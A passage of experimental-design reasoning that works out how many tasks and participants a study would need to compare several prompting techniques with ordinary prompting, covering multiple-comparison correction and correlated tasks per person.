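n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 166

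A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170 tasks per group, or 1,360 across eight groups. Seven techniques are each compared with ordinary prompting, so there are also seven chances of a false success. A simple correction for this raises the requirement to about 265 tasks per group, or 2,120 in all.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but several tasks from one person usually aren't. Assigning each task to a group separately would partly deal with this, because it compares people with themselves. But somebody who learns from an interview to mention the financial year will probably also mention it in their next ordinary request. Keeping each person in one group would avoid this carryover, though METR warns that assigning whole people makes effects harder to detect. If each person contributed five tasks and the correlation between their results were 0.2, each group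 would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many tasks, or 306 instead of 170.

A sensible first stage would compare only the full procedure with ordinary prompting. With five tasks per person, it would need about 612 tasks from 124 people, which is fewer tasks than METR collected in its second experiment but about twice as many participants. If the full procedure did better, the separate groups could then be used to find out which techniques were responsible. Failing to find a difference wouldn't rule out a smaller benefit, because detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,560 independent tasks per group.
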